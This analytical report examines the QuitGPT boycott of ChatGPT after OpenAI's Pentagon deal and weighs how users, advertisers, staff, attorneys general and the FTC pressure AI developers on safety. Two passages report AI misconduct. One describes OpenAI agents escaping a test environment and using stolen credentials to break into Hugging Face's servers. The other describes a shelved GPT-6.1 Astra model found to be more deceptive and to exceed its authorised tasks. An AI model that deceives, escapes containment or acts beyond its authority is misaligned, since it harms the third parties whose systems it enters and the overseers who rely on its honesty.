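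QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant explained in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that this total included people who cancelled subscriptions, shared boycott messages or signed up on the campaign's website. ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users, so even if all 1.5 million had quit, they would have been 0.17 percent of its users. A later blog post, *Raving Against the Machine*, put cancellations alone at more than four million, or 0.4 percent, but that number is unverified.

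### What had lasted by the summer

ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants had dropped to 46.4 percent by June, its first time below half, while Claude had grown by 640 percent, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (*Доля ChatGPT на рынке ИИ-ассистентов впервые упала ниже 50 процентов*). UNN lists the Pentagon deal and QuitGPT among the causes. A service with 1 million users that grew by 640 percent would have 7.4 million, so Claude could have grown that fast and still be much smaller than ChatGPT. ChatGPT could also have lost share while gaining users, as Uber did.

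Subscription data give a better idea of who stayed. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025:

| Paying for in December 2025 | People | Still paying for ChatGPT in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

Roughly a fifth of the people in the larger group had stopped paying, so the boycott led at most about that many of them to cancel, although the data may miss some cancellations. The true share was probably far smaller, since people routinely cancel subscriptions for ordinary reasons.

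Among those who had paid for both, about a quarter now paid only for Claude and one in 20 only for ChatGPT. People who knew both products tended to prefer Claude by a clear margin, but they may have been judging quality rather than reacting to the Pentagon deal. They had chosen to pay for Claude at least two months before the deal, and YipitData's figures do not show when they dropped ChatGPT.

Claude was also rising before the boycott. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January, according to Lee. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd before those advertisements and had been in the top ten since, but Lee's figures put it outside the top 20 as late as 22 February. Axios noted that businesses were adopting Claude quickly after several product launches. The boycott probably sped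 up a shift that had already started, but there are no monthly market shares like those for Uber and Lyft to show by how much.

The effect on OpenAI's revenue is also unclear. If all 1.5 million people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $360 million. The real loss must have been smaller, because many of them only shared a post or signed up for the boycott.

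### How OpenAI changed the wording

On Monday 2 March Altman published a memo he had sent to OpenAI's staff, announcing that the company would amend the agreement, as Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* describes. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he wrote, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The company published extracts of both versions in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department:

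| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | No specific limit | No use of it to track or monitor Americans |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion | Pentagon assurance that they would need a new agreement |
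| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | No change |

The line about bought data was the most useful addition. AI can combine a person's location, finances and search history into a detailed profile, and legal experts told Fortune (2026) that the law might not prevent this. A contract that allowed every lawful use could therefore have allowed such profiling. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new kinds of legal surveillance.

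The new wording still has gaps. Because the ban uses the word "intentionally", it may not cover information about Americans that the military picks up while watching foreigners. The ban also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a court could read as prohibiting only what the law already prohibits.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that contract law does not usually work this way and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. The published extracts mostly support the essay. They give a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous weapons, but cite the surveillance laws only by their ordinary names. The rule about human control depends on "Department policy" and gives no date.

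OpenAI also has safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It runs the models on its own cloud service with its own safety filters, keeps some of its staff involved, and says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. These safeguards could work even if the legal language is weak. But OpenAI would need to detect a violation and then be willing to cut off a customer that had just blacklisted another supplier.

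The amendment is a narrow standing rule under the grades used earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. An OpenAI spokesman said in September that the signed agreement prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

### The contract papers released in September

More of the contract became public when The Intercept sued the Pentagon and obtained over 400 pages of documents on its deals with the four AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes a 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract that provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help staff use the system. OpenAI had presented such engineers as a safeguard, but their job is also to make the technology useful in war.

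The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section. This difference is only weak evidence that OpenAI won better terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts.

In another document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down a military request. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon said that this was a draft and that OpenAI had rejected the language. A government lawyer had first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. If OpenAI's account is right, the company had resisted at least one Pentagon demand without any boycott. Either way, users cannot check what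 their boycott achieved.

### Why OpenAI amended the contract but kept it

Leaving ChatGPT was easy for the same reasons that leaving Uber had been. Claude and Google's Gemini both had free versions, and a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one. The main obstacle to switching was losing ChatGPT's record of a user's conversations and preferences. Boycotters posted guides to moving accounts, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing this record into Claude. OpenAI also responded about as fast as Uber, taking three days where Uber had taken five.

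The two demands differed much more in size. Travis Kalanick's seat on Trump's council earned Uber nothing, while OpenAI's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so the number of lost subscribers that would cost OpenAI as much revenue as the contract brought in is

$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{\$240} \approx 417{,}000.$$

That is 28 percent of the 1.5 million actions QuitGPT claimed. Enough people may have cancelled for long enough to match the contract's direct value, but this is far from certain.

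OpenAI's potential losses from conceding (C) went beyond the contract's value. OpenAI had just seen the government try to drive Anthropic out of military work for refusing its terms, and withdrawing from a signed agreement might have provoked a similar response. Uber faced no comparable threat when Kalanick left Trump's advisory council in 2017.

Changing the wording was a very small concession for OpenAI by comparison. The Pentagon said it had no plans for domestic surveillance, and it was in a poor position to lose a second supplier in a week. So OpenAI could meet the objection about surveillance, which many of its critics shared, and keep the Pentagon as a customer.

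Lawyers, journalists and some of OpenAI's own researchers also criticised the deal over the same weekend, and Altman addressed his memo to staff. The surge in uninstalls gave him a reason to act quickly, but criticism of specific clauses probably did more to determine what the amendment covered. QuitGPT had been campaigning for weeks over Brockman's donations and immigration enforcement, and there is no sign that OpenAI gave way on either.

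### Rewarding Anthropic for its refusal

The boycott also sent customers to Anthropic, which had just lost a government contract for holding to its limits. If the same 417,000 subscribers moved to Claude at $20 a month, Anthropic would replace the most it could have earned in a year from its Pentagon contract. That revenue might not make up for the rest of the punishment, since the label also restricted defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

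Some of these customers may not have realized that Anthropic objected to two uses of its models but was willing to do other military work. In March the US military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept.

QuitGPT had also recommended Gemini as an alternative. Two months later Google signed a classified agreement whose terms appeared looser than OpenAI's, and no user boycott of similar size followed. One likely reason is that Google was joining several companies that had already agreed, whereas OpenAI had replaced a rival within hours of that rival's punishment. That made a much simpler story and gave angry users an obvious place to go. The strength of a boycott is therefore a poor measure of how bad a contract is.

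Anthropic is still fighting the label in court, with mixed results. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so the company sued in two places. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

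On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic finally loses, other AI companies will have more reason to fear refusing the Pentagon, no matter how many users would reward them for refusing.

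### The campaign against AI money in elections

QuitGPT's organisers later returned to their original complaint, political spending, with a campaign called Bleeding the Future. It asks politicians to pledge to reject support from Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* names Brockman among the people behind the super PAC and accuses it of trying to destroy AI regulation. More than 50 organisations joined the campaign, and Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan took the pledge.

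This put the pressure on politicians, who could lose votes by accepting the money, and required nothing of OpenAI's customers. It also came as AI money was becoming a liability. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that on one race in New York, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

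Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races, although its network reported $34 million in cash. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) attributes the super PACs' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties, of which QuitGPT was only one part.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The politicians QuitGPT presents as signatories to its pledge are Democrats, so the pledge did not deprive the losing Republicans of money, and there is little reason to credit QuitGPT with their defeats.

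## How each kind of pressure bears on AI developers' safety decisions

The boycott of ChatGPT was mainly about a military contract and political donations. Safety demands concern how an AI developer trains, tests or releases its models, which is closer to its main business. Developers have met some of the easier demands, such as letting former employees criticise the company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic postponed a training run, but there is little evidence that outside campaigns caused either decision.

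### What users and advertisers could withhold

Consumers supplied about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). By November the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the split between consumers and businesses as even, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue extended to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November.

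ChatGPT's advertising is small but growing fast. It reached $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026), and $3 billion by early December, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm, draws on the company's share prospectus for the other figures:

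| Source of revenue | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | About 50% | Most of the 79% that comes from usage charges, plus business subscriptions |
| Consumer subscriptions | About 44% | Less than 21% |
| Advertising | About 6% | None |

The 44 percent assumes that OpenAI counts advertising as consumer revenue and earns the rest of that half from subscriptions. That comes to $22 billion a year from just over 100 million subscribers, or about $220 each. If 1 percent of them left for a year, OpenAI would lose

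$$0.01 \times \$22\text{ billion} = \$220\text{ million},$$

or 0.4 percent of its revenue. The same loss would cost Anthropic at most 0.2 percent, about $170 million at its October rate of $80 billion a year. Even if all 1.5 million actions that QuitGPT claimed had been cancellations lasting a year, they would have cost OpenAI only about 0.7 percent of its present revenue.

People who use ChatGPT for free have much less power. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and its advertising brings in less than $3 a year for each one who does not subscribe. Some of these users may cost OpenAI more to serve than they bring in. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company now wants its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base. That makes losing free users less of a threat.

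A boycott by paying users would hurt OpenAI more now than it would have in the summer. Its consumer revenue grew 20 percent in the third quarter, fast enough to replace a 1 percent loss within a week. Its total revenue then stayed flat for two months while it was trying to raise $20 billion from investors. Even a small loss could then make revenue fall, which would be awkward to explain before a share sale.

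Advertisers don't yet have much power over OpenAI. If a tenth of ChatGPT's advertising disappeared for a month, OpenAI would lose $25 million, or 0.05 percent of its annual revenue. The advertisements usually appear below an answer, and advertisers mostly pay for clicks or results, according to Caixin. Advertisers might object to appearing under an embarrassing answer, as YouTube's advertisers objected to extremist videos. They have less reason to care whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because that danger does not depend on where their advertisements run.

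### Whether business customers have asked for safety

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them would cost it an average of $4 billion a year at the October rate, more than 20 times as much as losing 1 percent of its subscribers. Many large customers buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

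There is no well-documented case of large business customers jointly pressing a developer to make its models less dangerous to the public. The Pentagon, the best-known customer to bargain over safety terms, demanded fewer restrictions.

Businesses do have reasons to ask for more. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up with the agents. A bank whose agent makes an unauthorised payment has to deal with the consequences itself, so it is likely to ask for agents that stay within their instructions, records of what the agents did, and compensation if they go wrong.

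Such terms could make models safer for everyone, since an agent that obeys a bank's limits may obey other limits too. But a customer bargains mainly over risks it would bear itself. Filters that stop a model from helping with a biological attack protect the public, and a customer may notice them only when they block its legitimate work.

### What OpenAI's staff won in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much power staff can have over an AI developer. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees defeated a nonprofit board whose duty to its mission rather than to investors gave it the authority to put safety ahead of profit. Many of them had a financial interest in the outcome because a sale of their shares was pending.

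OpenAI's staff won a concession more closely related to safety in May 2024. Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised the day after the report. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

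OpenAI gave up little by conceding, because it said it had never taken anyone's shares under the clause. Refusing would have worried every employee with shares and made recruiting harder. The change was a standing rule, and it mainly helped outsiders, who could now hear from people who had seen OpenAI's safety work. Google made a similar promise to its British staff in November 2026.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

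The right to criticise a former employer does not protect current employees. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

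OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out about safety. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

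Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks was mishandled. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can share more than a policy allows while doing the work the company has promised to support. Uncertainty about what the policy allows may be enough to make other employees say less to outside evaluators.

The three made that point in an open letter on 8 October. They warned that the company's statements had made colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promises to allow outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a public statement and an internal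 memo defending the dismissals.

### How AI-written code changes employees' power

In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's new code, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. This could give employees more power, because one engineer's departure interrupts more work than before, or less, because colleagues can use Claude to take over that work more quickly. For routine programming, the second effect probably matters more.

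People still choose what to build and judge whether it worked. Google said in October that a human had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes, according to Decrypt. A small number of senior researchers therefore likely have the most power among employees, as Alex Turner assumed at DeepMind, and that number may shrink as AI does more of the research. A smaller staff would also leave fewer people who could tell outsiders that something had gone wrong.

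Employees' shares may also affect their willingness to protest. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026. An employee who has become rich can afford to resign, but one with unsold shares loses money if a protest hurts the company. Anthropic also gives its employees a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company true to its mission. Employees could therefore use their formal power to weaken a safeguard as well as to defend one.

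### The missing report on Gemini 2.5

Outside experts and advocates have had some success getting developers to publish information. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess the risks of their most capable models and to be open about how they did so. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, justifying the omission by calling the release experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later, which critics found thin.

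PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, protested outside DeepMind's London office that summer. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google told Time that it was keeping its commitments.

The campaign asked Google for a report that would cost little to produce, and anyone could check whether Google had published it. If ten people costing $1 million a year each spent a month on the report, it would cost less than $1 million. But refusing would also have cost Google little, since few customers would leave Gemini over a missing document. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also published a report on the model's most serious risks.

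The letter may have contributed to that change, but so may new laws. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. In September, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, starting in January 2026. Google would soon have had to publish such reports anyway. The advocates' strongest claim is that they drew attention to a broken promise while lawmakers were deciding whether to rely on voluntary commitments.

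Advocates had already made a demand that would have been far more expensive to meet. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent AI researchers. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

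### Why two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI

State officials obtained the most substantial safety concession so far. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later created and controlled a company to raise money. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees, academics and charities urged the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. State attorneys general can go to court if a charity's assets no longer serve its purpose.

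In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it credited discussions with both offices. The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring that October, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new company.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can order the company to halt a model's release.

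The attorneys general were in a much stronger position than boycott organisers because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Up to $20 billion of a funding round depended on completing it by the end of the year. In the formula for R, the cost of refusing, both the probability and the penalty were therefore high. OpenAI could also meet the officials' conditions and still restructure, whereas its strictest critics wanted to prevent the restructuring altogether.

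It is unclear how much these powers have changed. According to Bot Mutiny, the dismissed researchers addressed their letter partly to the same safety committee, which gave them a body above the company's managers to complain to. But OpenAI did not reverse the dismissals in the days that followed. A committee that can halt a release will do so only if it learns about a danger and is willing to act, and it depends heavily on the company's staff for that information.

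### The FTC's inquiries and how a promise becomes enforceable

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026 for possible violations of consumer protection law. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

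A subpoena demands evidence and does not show that a company broke the law. A judge found that the FTC's earlier demand to Media Matters was probably retaliatory, which is a reason to be cautious about the FTC's motives here. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's label. However, the inquiry also covers OpenAI, which had become a Pentagon supplier, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

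The FTC has no general power to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. It can act against deception, which makes a developer's own promises important. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. A developer publishes a specific claim, for example that it tests every new model for certain dangers before release.
2. Customers could reasonably rely on the claim when deciding whether to use the product.
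3. An employee, a researcher or an incident reveals that the developer did not do what it had claimed.
4. The FTC alleges deception and usually negotiates a consent order.
5. The order turns the claim into a duty, and each later breach can bring a fine.

The 2012 order against Facebook and the company's $5 billion penalty in 2019 followed this course. The process is slow and works only for specific claims, because a regulator can test almost nothing in a promise to "take safety seriously."

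California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only in narrower circumstances. Compliance can therefore depend heavily on how a developer words its framework. The maximum fine for one violation is also tiny for OpenAI, which takes in that much about every ten minutes.

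If a developer sells shares, investors can also sue over false statements in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus covers its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If executives knew that such a statement was false, shareholders could have a claim, even though the policy is voluntary.

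Legal risk can also encourage companies to promise less, because a regulator cannot hold a company to a pledge it has openly withdrawn. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, Time reported. The company said that stopping alone would do little good if its rivals continued, so legal risk may not have prompted the change.

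### Ranking safety demands by cost

Safety demands range from peripheral to core, even when the same advocates make them:

| Demand | Main cost to the developer | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | A few people's time, and possible embarrassment | Google published one late in 2025, then one on release day |
| Allow outside tests | Staff time, access to secrets and unwelcome findings | OpenAI invited METR in, then dismissed three safety researchers |
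| Enforce existing rules on misuse | Revenue from customers who break them | Anthropic acts against violators but still earned money from them |
| Delay a release | Revenue the model would have earned in the meantime | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Delay a training run | Later release of the next model | Anthropic waited at least six weeks |
| Stop training more capable models | The company's main plan | No leading developer has agreed |

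Outside tests cost little but can be harder to accept than a report, because the company does not control what the testers find. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was still willing to let evaluators work inside the company.

Enforcing existing rules can cost a developer substantial revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Losing all of them would cost as much as losing a quarter to a third of its subscription revenue. Some of these violations may be unrelated to safety, so removing only the dangerous customers would cost less. Still, a demand that Anthropic fully enforce its own rules would count as a core demand under the 1 percent rule.

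The cost of delaying a release depends on how much the model would have earned. If it would have raised annual revenue by a fraction $g$ and the company releases it $m$ months late, the share of a year's revenue lost is about

$$g \times \frac{m}{12}.$$

If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, releasing it one month late costs the developer about 0.8 percent of annual revenue, and releasing it six months late costs 5 percent. A delay can therefore go from peripheral to core as it gets longer. The formula leaves out the revenue lost when customers switch to a rival during the delay and don't come back, which matters more when rivals release new models every few weeks.

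Stopping the development of new models altogether would change an AI developer's core business by any definition. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power, and expects to incur roughly half of that before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year. Its current annualised revenue is $80 billion. Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers, but it would struggle to attract enough customers with models that had stopped improving. Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

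### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

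The decision could have been expensive. OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was about 20 percent below its internal forecast, which implies a forecast of about $62.5 billion a year and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. The Journal's sources blamed the shortfall at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and competition was also growing. If the missing model accounted for even a tenth of the shortfall, it cost OpenAI about $100 million a month, close to what the Pentagon contract could bring in in a year.

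No campaign had asked OpenAI to hold back this model, and the public could not have known about its test results. Pressure may still have affected the decision indirectly. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier, METR had just published its report, and the FTC was investigating. Another incident involving a model that OpenAI knew to be worse would have been very hard to defend. These events raised P, the damage to reputation, and L, the expected legal costs.

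But OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to shelve the model. Businesses now supply half of its revenue, and an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority is a bad product. As with YouTube's advertising controls, the safer choice helped sales. The shelving shows that OpenAI will bear a substantial short-term cost when a model fails its tests, but not whether it would do the same for a model that customers loved and that posed a serious danger mainly to other people.

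### Why Anthropic postponed its next training run

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research but also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

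The delay went further than the company had seemed willing to go in October. Mowshowitz read its prospectus as ruling out slowing down unilaterally, except by admitting outside evaluators. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. His statement is useful evidence, but a chief executive would rather present such a decision as voluntary than as a response to critics or an FTC inquiry.

Anthropic's own policy is at least as plausible a cause. Four weeks before the announcement, the company had told investors that it might soon reach the threshold for dramatically faster progress, which would bring extra safety rules into effect. More time for security and alignment work would help it prepare for them. Amodei had also been arguing for the whole industry to slow down, and a company that slows down first can make that argument more credibly.

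The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it appears. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company spent $5 billion that quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost much more than long-term contracts. Computers that are not training a new model can serve customers instead, so postponing the run could have reduced the need for expensive extra capacity. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for the delay, and the pause on releases could still lose it customers.

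Investors had little power to stop the delay. Anthropic had completed its share sale 11 days earlier, and its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust can choose a majority of the board, and the company's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against profit. Shareholders who disliked the decision could sell, but on 4 December the shares were still 45 percent above their original price, according to Forlini.

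Advocates who want development to stop would get little from a delay of this length. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that postponing the run would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic can continue smaller experiments during the wait, and its competitors can continue their work. The 2023 letter asked every laboratory to stop for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not.
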